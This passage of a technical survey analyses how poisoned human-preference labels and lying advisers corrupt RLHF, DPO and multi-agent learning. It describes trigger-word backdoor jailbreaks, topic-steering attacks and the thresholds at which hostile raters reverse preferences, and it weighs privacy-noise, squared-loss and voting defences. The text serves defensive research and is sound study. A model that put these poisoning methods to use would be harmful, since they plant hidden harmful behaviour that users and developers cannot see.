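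$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(a) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\Big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the language model before preference training. The second term, KL regularisation, penalises the policy for moving away from $\pi_0$, and a larger $\beta$ makes the penalty stronger. The best policy gives each reply with probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges this formula to express the reward through the policy's own probabilities, so the labels can train the language model without a separate reward model.

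Both methods can train a model to almost always give a reply that only a narrow majority of raters prefer. Suppose $\pi_0$ gives two replies equally often and $\beta = 0.1$. If 60% of raters prefer the first reply, the trained model gives it 98% of the time. If hostile raters push that share down to 49%, the model gives it 40% of the time. A small hostile group therefore has the most influence on questions that divide the honest raters, and on rare topics that few people label.

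### Attacks with few labels

In an early demonstration, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated raters who add a secret trigger word to their prompts and mark the more harmful reply as better. With 0.5% of the labels false, the reward model's accuracy at spotting harmful replies fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts held up even with 10% false labels. Corrupting the final language model took about 5% false labels, although fewer were enough when the attack concentrated on one harmful topic or when training ran for longer. The attacker has less control over the language model's training because the model writes new replies and the reward model scores them.

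In 2026, Ghitu and Wicker tested a newer attack on three models trained with DPO. The attack changed 10% of the preference data to make the models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. It succeeded between 1% and 49% of the time, depending on the model, the subject and how randomly the model chose its words. The models in both studies have at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the results don't show how many false labels a leading model would tolerate.

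### Corruption before or after the flip

As in locally private bandits, the damage depends on whether hostile raters corrupt the labels before or after the noise is added. Let a label be $+1$ if the rater prefers the first reply and $-1$ otherwise. Randomised response divides the average label by $c(\varepsilon) = (e^{\varepsilon}+1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$, which is 2.2 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 20 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. To correct for this, the learner multiplies the average report by $c(\varepsilon)$.

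Now suppose the honest labels average $\mu$ and a share $\alpha$ of the raters are hostile and all want the answer $-1$. If they falsify their labels before the flip, the noise shrinks true and false labels alike, and the learner's estimate is

$$c(\varepsilon)\Big[(1-\alpha)\frac{\mu}{c(\varepsilon)} - \frac{\alpha}{c(\varepsilon)}\Big] = (1-\alpha)\mu - \alpha .$$

If they overwrite their reports after the flip, the false reports keep their full size, but the learner multiplies them anyway:

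$$c(\varepsilon)\Big[(1-\alpha)\frac{\mu}{c(\varepsilon)} - \alpha\Big] = (1-\alpha)\mu - c(\varepsilon)\,\alpha .$$

The table gives the results when the honest average is 0.20 (60% of honest raters prefer the first reply) and 5% of raters are hostile. The last column uses the same starting model and $\beta$ as before.

| Corruption | Estimated average label | Apparent share preferring the first reply | How often the trained model gives it |
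|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 60% | 98% |
| Before the flip, any $\varepsilon$ | 0.14 | 57% | 94% |
| After the flip, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.08 | 54% | 84% |
| After the flip, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | −0.81 | 9% | Almost never |

In the last row, one rater in twenty reverses the preference of the other nineteen. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the random error in the estimate falls from about 0.2 with 10,000 labels to 0.02 with a million, but the estimate still settles at −0.81. Hostile raters who act before the flip reverse this preference once they make up 17% of the group. If they act after it, 8.5% is enough at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 1% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

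Where the flip takes place matters in practice. If it happens on the rater's own device, a hostile rater can alter the software and send any report. If the labelling platform flips each label as it arrives, raters can tamper with a label only before the flip, but they must trust the platform with their true answers. Someone who breaks into the platform's database of flipped labels can also corrupt them, even if every rater is honest.

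### A loss that limits each label

*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2025) proves guarantees for both orders, and these apply to policies of any form, including neural networks. It starts from χPO, a variant of DPO with an extra penalty for making a reply far more likely than it was under $\pi_0$. Like DPO, χPO uses the log loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the observed label. This loss has no upper limit, so a false label to which the model assigns a probability near zero can have a very large influence on the model.

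Square χPO replaces the log loss with a squared loss,

$$\sum_i \big[m_i - c(\varepsilon) z_i\big]^2 ,$$

where $z_i$ is the report for pair $i$ and $m_i$, between −1 and 1, is the average label that the model predicts for that pair. Reversing one report changes the total by at most $4c(\varepsilon)$.

The cap doesn't remove the bias in the worked example. If many raters label the same pair, the prediction that minimises the squared loss is $c(\varepsilon)$ times the average report, so the learner still arrives at 0.08 or −0.81.

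The guarantees assume Huber corruption of the labels and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the best regularised one. With $n$ labels, the trained policy's reward falls short of that of any comparison policy by at most the order of

$$\kappa\Big(c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}} + \sqrt{\alpha}\Big) \quad\text{or}\quad \kappa\Big(c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}} + \sqrt{c(\varepsilon)\,\alpha}\Big),$$

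for corruption before and after the flip respectively. The factor $\kappa$ is larger when the comparison policy favours replies that are rare in the data. For a policy that always gives a reply that $\pi_0$ gives 1% of the time, it is ten times its minimum. The learner does not need to know $\alpha$ or which order applies.

Zhou and colleagues also analyse a trusted server that receives the true labels and adds the noise itself. The server calculates the squared loss $L$ of every candidate policy and picks one by the exponential mechanism, with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon L/8}$. This works because changing one record, including its prompt and replies, moves $L$ by at most 4. Attackers cannot act after the noise, and the two costs simply add up:

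$$\kappa\Big(\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\Big)\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}} + \sqrt{\alpha}\Big).$$

The noise also does less harm, multiplying the first term by 4.2 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, compared with 20 under randomised response. However, the method requires scoring every setting of the model's parameters, which no computer could do for a large network. Zhou and colleagues offer the result as a benchmark for practical methods.

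### Whether the gap between the orders survives

These are only upper bounds, so the gap between the two orders could have been an artefact of one proof. In May 2025, *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) provided further evidence for the gap. Zhou and colleagues consider a stronger attacker, who inspects the dataset and chooses which labels to falsify. They also assume that rewards depend linearly on known features, which turns both RLHF and DPO into a form of logistic regression. The learner keeps the log loss but rescales each report so that its average is correct. Corruption then adds $\sqrt{\alpha}$ to the error bound if it happens before the flip and $c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\alpha}$ if it happens after. If the data cover all the features well, these terms become $\alpha$ and $c(\varepsilon)\alpha$. Zhou and colleagues report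 the same gap in experiments with GPT-2 Large, an old and small language model.

In December 2025, *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) proved that Square χPO performs better than its first analysis implied. The algorithm is unchanged, but the corruption term in the bound falls to $\alpha$ when labels are corrupted before the flip and to $c(\varepsilon)\alpha$ when they are corrupted after it. The table gives this term for 5% false labels, leaving out constants and $\kappa$.

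| Analysis | Before the flip | After, $\varepsilon = 1$ | After, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rewards, stronger attacker | 0.22 | 0.48 | 4.5 |
| Square χPO, first proof | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Square χPO, new proof | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.0 |

The gap between the two orders is wider in the new proof, with a ratio of $c(\varepsilon)$, as in the worked example, rather than the $\sqrt{c(\varepsilon)}$ of the first proof. Weng and colleagues also argue that no method can remove this gap, because learning from comparisons is at least as hard as the bandit problem in which the learner sees the rewards directly, and Zhou and Zhang had already proved matching lower bounds for that problem. The same gap appears in online training, where raters label new replies as the model learns, even if the attacker adapts to earlier rounds.

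These results describe how the loss grows, but they give no usable figure for a real model. The factor $\kappa$ contains $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward, and with $R = 5$ that term alone exceeds 22,000.

Weng and colleagues also show that the squared loss is unnecessary when every labeller is honest, because the ordinary log loss does about as well if the learner builds the known flip probability into its predictions. Whether the log loss can also withstand corrupted labels is still unknown.

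Even with honest raters, randomised response removes most of the information in the labels at small $\varepsilon$. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) finds that $n$ randomised labels are worth about $n/c(\varepsilon)^2$ original ones, and proves a matching lower bound. By this rule, 10,000 randomised labels are worth about 2,100 original ones at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 25 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

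### Raters who supply many labels

The guarantee so far covers only a single label, but a paid rater may supply hundreds. User-level privacy treats all of one rater's labels as a single contribution. With randomised response, this requires a rater who supplies $m$ labels to randomise each one with privacy parameter $\varepsilon/m$.

This quickly becomes impractical. One test in Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, has 1,800 raters with 50 labels each and $\varepsilon = 3$. Randomised response would split $\varepsilon$ across each rater's labels, leaving 0.06 per label and a multiplier of 33. By the rule above, the 90,000 labels would then be worth about 80 noise-free ones. The error also grows as each rater supplies more labels. The method would be easy to attack as well, since 11 of the 1,800 raters could reverse a 60%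 preference by overwriting their reports.

Zhang and colleagues have a trusted server add the noise instead. At each step it works as follows:

1. The server picks a random batch of raters and averages the gradient over each rater's labels.
2. A noisy test checks whether at least about 80% of the pairs of raters have averages within a distance $\tau$ of each other. If they don't, training stops.
3. The server drops raters whose averages are far from at least half of the others.
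4. It averages the rest and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to $\tau$.

An average over many labels varies less by chance, so $\tau$ can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the noise shrinks with it. In a test on summarising Reddit posts with the language model Gemma-2-2B, the trained model beat its starting model 63% of the time at $\varepsilon = 8$ but only 39% of the time at $\varepsilon = 3$, so preference training with the noise used at $\varepsilon = 3$ made the summaries worse.

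Zhang and colleagues study privacy and do not test hostile raters, but by the general inequality for central noise, their guarantee also limits a rater's total influence. The table ignores $\delta$ and gives the lowest average reward that hostile raters could cause if training on honest labels would earn 0.80 out of 1.

| $\varepsilon$ per rater | Floor with 1 hostile rater | Floor with 5 hostile raters |
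|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.04 | Almost 0 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | Almost 0 |

The two settings in the experiments therefore guarantee almost nothing. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would give a useful limit, but it requires far more noise than the amount that already spoiled the summaries, and noise in many dimensions easily outweighs a gradient.

The guarantee protects only labels, but in Rando and Tramèr's attack the hostile raters also write prompts. Attackers could also use the test in step 2 to prevent the operator from training a policy, even without corrupting one. If about 11% of the raters in a batch chose labels that put their averages far from everyone else's, fewer than 80% of the pairs would be close and training would stop.

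### Randomness that is already there

A language model generates words partly at random, which can provide some privacy. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the formula for the best regularised policy, $\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$. This is a form of the exponential mechanism with the learned reward as the score. If one label can change any reply's reward by at most $\Delta$, a reply drawn from the policy satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 2\Delta/\beta$, without added noise.

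For RLHF with $n$ labels, a linear reward model with $d$ features and data that cover all the features, they obtain

$$\varepsilon = \frac{(2+2e^{2B})\,k\,d}{n\beta},$$

where $B$ limits the length of the reward model's list of weights and $k$ is larger when the coverage is poorer. With 100 features, 100,000 labels, $\beta = 0.1$ and $B = k = 1$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.17. One false label can then raise the probability of any reply by at most 18%. The result is very sensitive to $B$, and at $B = 3$ the same calculation gives a useless $\varepsilon$ of 8.

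As a privacy guarantee, this covers only one reply. After $T$ replies the guarantee weakens to $T\varepsilon$, because an observer can compare the replies, and a public chatbot gives millions of them. Repetition matters much less for poisoning. Each reply is at most 18% more likely to be harmful, so the expected number of harmful replies also rises by at most 18%, however many replies the model gives. However, the limit weakens with each additional false label. Six false labels bring $\varepsilon$ to about 1, and if 5% of the 100,000 labels were false, the limit would be meaningless.

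Raters cannot remove this randomness, because the operator samples the replies, but it disappears if the operator always chooses the most likely reply. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact best policy, or one whose probabilities are very close to it, and developers have no practical way to check this for a large network. A stronger penalty improves the guarantee, but it also keeps the model closer to $\pi_0$, which reduces the influence of honest raters as well as corrupted ones.

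### Defences without noise

Some methods limit the damage from false labels without adding noise. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026), a rater compares each new trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory. An attacker sees the true label and may reverse up to $C$ labels over $K$ episodes. A false label does the most damage when the comparison involves features the learner knows little about, so the learner gives such comparisons less weight. It sets the weight before the label arrives so that the attacker can't use the label to influence the weight.

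For average reward, with $d$ features, $K$ episodes and $C$ false labels, the regret is on the order of $d(\sqrt{K} + C)$, ignoring logarithms and a factor for how clearly labels reflect rewards. Over 10,000 episodes, 100 false labels therefore add about as much regret as ordinary learning. If the operator cares only about the worst 10% of episodes, the first term roughly triples and the second grows tenfold. The learner needs an upper limit on $C$ in advance.

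Ghitu and Wicker's certificates (February 2026) instead come from splitting the data and voting, as in COPA. Each model learns from one part of the data, called a shard, and the models vote on every token (a word or part of a word).

For tool calls, they split 50,000 examples into 500 shards and fine-tuned a billion-parameter model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the group call a different valid tool. This method can certify at most about 250 examples with 500 models, so the models must have been almost unanimous. The group chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running the models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Training only the last three layers made this about six times faster but reduced the accuracy to 54% and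 the median certificate to 163 examples.

The certificates for preference tuning are much smaller because Ghitu and Wicker used only 20 shards. They trained three models with DPO on a public dataset of human preferences. The table shows the share of prompts with a certificate for the first token, as a range across the three models.

| Guarantee for the first token | 5 changed examples | 9 changed examples |
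|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| It does not become a chosen harmful token | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| The same, for 100 prompts taken together | 100% | 93–99% |

Ghitu and Wicker emphasise the figures above 90% for nine changed examples, but these are collective guarantees. They are calculated on the assumption that the attacker must use the same nine changes against all 100 prompts, and they show how many prompts are guaranteed to stay safe, but not which ones. For an operator concerned about one particular prompt, the relevant figures are in the row above.

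The vote also cut the success rate of the attack that changed 10% of the preference data, from as much as 49% against a single model to less than 6% against the group. With so many changes, poisoned examples almost certainly reached every shard, so the certificate does not apply. The attack also wasn't designed to beat a vote.

These certificates count examples, but an operator may need to know how many hostile raters the system can tolerate. A single rater with 50 labels could affect most of the 20 shards, which would leave no guarantee. Putting all of a rater's labels in the same shard would solve this, as COPA does with each trajectory. With 20 shards, the vote could then tolerate at most nine or ten hostile raters, and only on prompts where nearly all the models agree. Central noise at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per rater would guarantee half the average reward against six hostile raters, if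 the model could still learn under that much noise.

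## Agents that take advice from one another

Reinforcement learning agents can also learn from each other without a central server. A cleaning robot that reaches an unfamiliar corner can ask nearby robots what to do there instead of learning by hitting the wall. Researchers call this agent advising. Some agents may deliberately give false advice, and no server combines the answers or adds noise to them, so each agent has to decide for itself which others to ask and how much to trust their advice.

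An adviser can name an action, or it can send its Q-values, its estimates of the total future reward of each action in a given state. To mislead, a lying adviser only has to give a bad action the highest value. Agents usually judge how well they know a state by how often they have visited it. They ask for advice when that number is low and give it when the number is high. Because messages use battery power, each agent often has a fixed communication budget.

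### Choosing an adviser

*Differentially Private Malicious Agent Avoidance in Multiagent Advising Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses differential privacy to make learners less dependent on any one adviser. The learner gives each neighbour $i$ a score $q_i$ for how useful its past advice was. In the version in Zhu and colleagues' survey, the learner uses the exponential mechanism to pick one neighbour, with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon q_i/2\Delta}$.

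Suppose three honest advisers score 1, a liar scores 0, and one report can change a score by at most $\Delta = 1$. The learner asks the liar with probability $1/(1+3e^{0.5})$, or about 0.17, at $\varepsilon = 1$, and about 0.03 at $\varepsilon = 5$. A learner that ignored the scores would ask the liar a quarter of the time, and one that always asked a top scorer would never ask the liar. The protection therefore comes from the scores, and the added randomness weakens it.

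Randomness helps only when the scores are wrong. The table shows how often the learner asks the liar, including a case where the liar is one point ahead.

| Setting | Liar 1 point behind | All scores equal | Liar 1 point ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 24% | 25% | 26% |
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | 17% | 25% | 35% |
| $\varepsilon = 5$ | 3% | 25% | 80% |
| Always ask a top scorer | 0% | 25% | 100% |

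One changed report can multiply any neighbour's chance of selection by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, but the effects of many false reports can still accumulate. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a lying neighbour with a ten-point lead receives 98% of the questions.

How easily a lying adviser can do harm depends on where advisers' scores come from. If the learner scores advisers by the rewards it earns after following their advice, a liar has to give good advice for a while before it can do harm. Zhu and colleagues write that the choice of adviser depends on "the reward history provided by neighbors". If neighbours report their own histories, a liar can invent a good one.

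The learner adds the randomness itself, so no adviser can remove it. However, the randomness affects only which adviser the learner chooses. A dishonest adviser answers after that choice, and the mechanism does not limit how bad the answer can be.

### How long a record the learner needs

A standard bound shows how large a lead honest advisers need before the learner reliably prefers them. With $k$ options, the exponential mechanism picks one whose score is within

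$$\frac{2\Delta\ln(k/\beta)}{\varepsilon}$$

of the best with probability at least $1-\beta$, as *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (2014) explains. With four advisers, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, this distance is 8.8 points. The bound has to cover cases where most advisers lie. If three of the four are honest, a lead of 3.7 points is enough to keep the liar's share of the questions below 5%. If three of the four are liars, the honest one needs a lead of about 8.1.

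Ye and colleagues also use the privacy budget to limit communication. Each question uses part of a total $\varepsilon$, and the agents stop asking for advice when none is left. With a total of 10, a learner can ask ten questions at $\varepsilon = 1$ or a hundred at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. This is a convenient way to reduce messages, but a total of 10 gives no useful limit on the influence of an adviser that affects every choice.

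A strict limit on total $\varepsilon$ makes the filter almost useless. If a hundred questions share a total of $\varepsilon = 1$, each gets 0.01, and a liar one point behind still receives 24.9% of the questions. To reduce this to 5%, the honest advisers would need a lead of about 370 points, which they cannot build in a hundred questions if each answer adds at most one point.

### Evidence for the method

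The full paper is behind a paywall, and its public abstract gives no experimental figures. In the survey, Zhu and colleagues report that the method earned more reward, learned faster and sent fewer messages than a baseline in which learners broadcast their questions to every neighbour. They also give no figures for these results, and they list the method's inability to identify malicious agents as a disadvantage.

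This comparison cannot show whether the noise helped, because the baseline lacked both the noise and the scoring of advisers. The example above suggests that the scoring matters more. A test of the same scoring with and without noise would settle the question, but neither the abstract nor the survey mentions one.

The two descriptions also differ on the mechanism. According to the abstract, Ye and colleagues add Laplace noise to the rewards that learners use to select advisers. If the learner in the example added Laplace noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$ to each score and asked the neighbour with the highest noisy score, it would ask the liar about 10% of the time at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.2% at $\varepsilon = 5$. These probabilities are lower than with the exponential mechanism, but more noise still makes the learner more likely to ask a liar with a low score.

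*Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by the same group, uses differential privacy for a different purpose. Normally, an adviser can help only if it has visited the exact state the learner asks about. This method lets the learner use advice from a neighbouring state, with Laplace noise to mask the difference. In one example, search-and-rescue robots see the eight cells around them, and two states count as neighbours if they differ in a single cell.

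Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much the advice changes between similar states, but not what a lying adviser can say. The paper's method is meant to speed up learning rather than provide security. Even honest advice can mislead, because similar states differ in one cell, and that cell might contain an obstacle in the robot's path.

### Scoring advisers without noise

Newer methods keep the scores but omit the noise. In *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025), the agent uses Bayesian inference to estimate what type of adviser it has. For example, suppose the agent initially thinks an adviser is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or malicious (right 10% of the time). Each wrong answer multiplies the odds that the adviser is malicious by nine, so after three wrong answers the probability that it is reliable is about 0.1%.

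The same arithmetic helps an adviser that starts out honest and later lies. After ten correct answers, it takes ten wrong ones to bring the estimate back to even. Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent can adapt when an adviser's reliability changes. Asking is also an action with a penalty, so the agent can save its questions for important moments.

*BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, September 2026) applies a similar idea to language models that consult each other. The model that makes the final decision keeps a running estimate of each adviser's reliability and uses it to decide how much weight to give the advice, or whether to work alone. In tests with six such models on nine benchmarks, this method withstood misleading advice better than debate or majority voting. On the harder tasks, it also did better than working alone at every level of misleading advice tested. An adviser that knows how the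 estimate works might do more damage than these tests showed.

### Sharing experience with local noise

Advisers may add noise to protect their privacy, because a learner that asks enough questions can reconstruct an adviser's Q-values and infer where it has been and what it plans to do. In *BRNES*, Hossain, La and colleagues (2023) try to prevent this while also protecting learners from advisers that lie. They argue that the random selection used by Ye and colleagues does not stop a strategic attacker.

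In this method, a learner asks for advice only from agents within a zone around its current position. All agents start each episode in random places, so a corrupted agent rarely stays close to the same learner. For each action, the learner averages the Q-values it receives, then combines that average with its own estimate, using weights of 0.15 for the average and 0.85 for its own. If its estimate for an action is 4 and the average advice is 10, the new estimate is 4.9.

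This weighting protects the learner less than it seems to. In the experiments, the learner's own reward moves an estimate by 10% per step, while advice moves it by 15%. If the learner takes advice on every visit to a state, the advice eventually determines about 57% of its estimate for an action it keeps choosing and all of its estimate for an action it never tries. The learner also uses a plain average, and the published algorithm sets no limit on the values an adviser can send.

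The advisers add noise by a version of randomised response for more than two answers. Each keeps the true Q-value of an action with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon/4}}{3+e^{\varepsilon/4}},$$

and otherwise replaces it with one of its values for the other three actions. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the setting in the main experiments, this probability is 30%, barely above the 25% of a random guess. If an adviser's true values are 8, 5, 4 and 3, its reports average 5.2, 5.0, 4.9 and 4.9. The learner can still tell roughly how good the state is, but it learns very little about which action is best.

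The attack in the experiments also shuffles an adviser's Q-values among the actions, then adds false noise about as large as the maximum reward. The defensive noise therefore has part of the same effect on honest advice. It doesn't restrain dishonest advisers, because they can skip adding it, and it interferes with averaging in the same way as local noise on gradient updates.

Hossain and colleagues prove a privacy guarantee for the noise by assuming that all advisers draw their reports from the same list of possible values. In the published algorithm, however, each adviser draws from its own four Q-values. If one adviser's values are 8, 5, 4 and 3 and another's are 9, 7, 6 and 2, a report of 8 must have come from the first. The noise therefore hides which action a value belongs to, but not the value.

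### Results in small grid worlds

Hossain and colleagues tested the method on agents that cross a grid to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. They compared it with differential advising and with AdhocTD, an advising method without noise or protection against liars. The table gives the average learning time in seconds before the agents reached the goal.

| Grid and number of agents | Malicious agents | AdhocTD | Differential advising | BRNES |
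|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 5 agents | None | 91 | 700 | 552 |
| 5 × 5, 5 agents | 40% | 4,170 | 970 | 754 |
| 10 × 10, 10 agents | None | 750 | 1,033 | 1,189 |
| 10 × 10, 10 agents | 40% | 15,640 | 2,660 | 1,878 |
| 30 × 30, 20 agents | None | 45,488 | 71,479 | 61,694 |
| 30 × 30, 20 agents | 40% | 245,426 | 146,296 | 103,787 |

The paper's headline figures come from the middle grid. With 40% malicious agents, BRNES was 8.3 times as fast as AdhocTD on that grid and 1.4 times as fast as differential advising. On the largest grid, it was only 2.4 times as fast as AdhocTD. Without malicious agents, AdhocTD was faster than BRNES on every grid, and six times as fast on the smallest.

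Neither baseline was designed to resist advisers that lie, and Hossain and colleagues did not compare their method with Ye and colleagues' method for avoiding malicious agents. They used a simple attack and acknowledge that more sophisticated ones exist. Their method helped against this attack in these grids, but there is no proof that learners will find a good policy when some advisers lie.

The noise seems to have slowed learning. With 30% malicious agents, BRNES learned faster at $\varepsilon = 1$ than at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, where the noise is stronger. The benefit of the noise was privacy. Without it, a curious learner could infer an adviser's movements more than 70% of the time within 3,000 episodes, and stronger noise reduced this rate. The method's resistance to malicious agents must therefore come from its other parts, such as the random starting positions and the changing zones.

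Noise on shared values also forces anomaly checks to tolerate larger deviations. Hossain and La (2023) found in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that attackers in a simulated grid world could exploit this tolerance.

### A proof for corrupted messages

In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (April 2026), Lee and Panagou prove a much stronger result for a narrower threat. All their agents are honest, but an attacker can alter or block messages on up to $F$ links in each round. Each agent sends its Q-value to its neighbours, who pass it on to their own neighbours. An agent uses a value only if it receives at least $3F+1$ matching copies, so it needs four when $F=1$.

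If the network has enough overlapping connections, every agent's estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1. Earlier methods, which discard extreme values, generally get only close to the optimum, because one agent may use a neighbour's value while that neighbour discards the agent's. This imbalance biases the result.

The method uses no noise. If every agent that passed on a value added fresh noise, no two copies would match and the learner would reject them all. The original sender could instead add noise once and send the same noisy value to everyone, but the proof does not cover how that noise would affect learning.

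Comparing copies also cannot expose a lying adviser, because the adviser can send the same false value along every route. In this setting, the agents want to minimise their average cost, but each agent's costs are private, so the others cannot independently check what a liar reports. Lee and Panagou note that finding the exact optimum is generally impossible when the agents themselves may be Byzantine.
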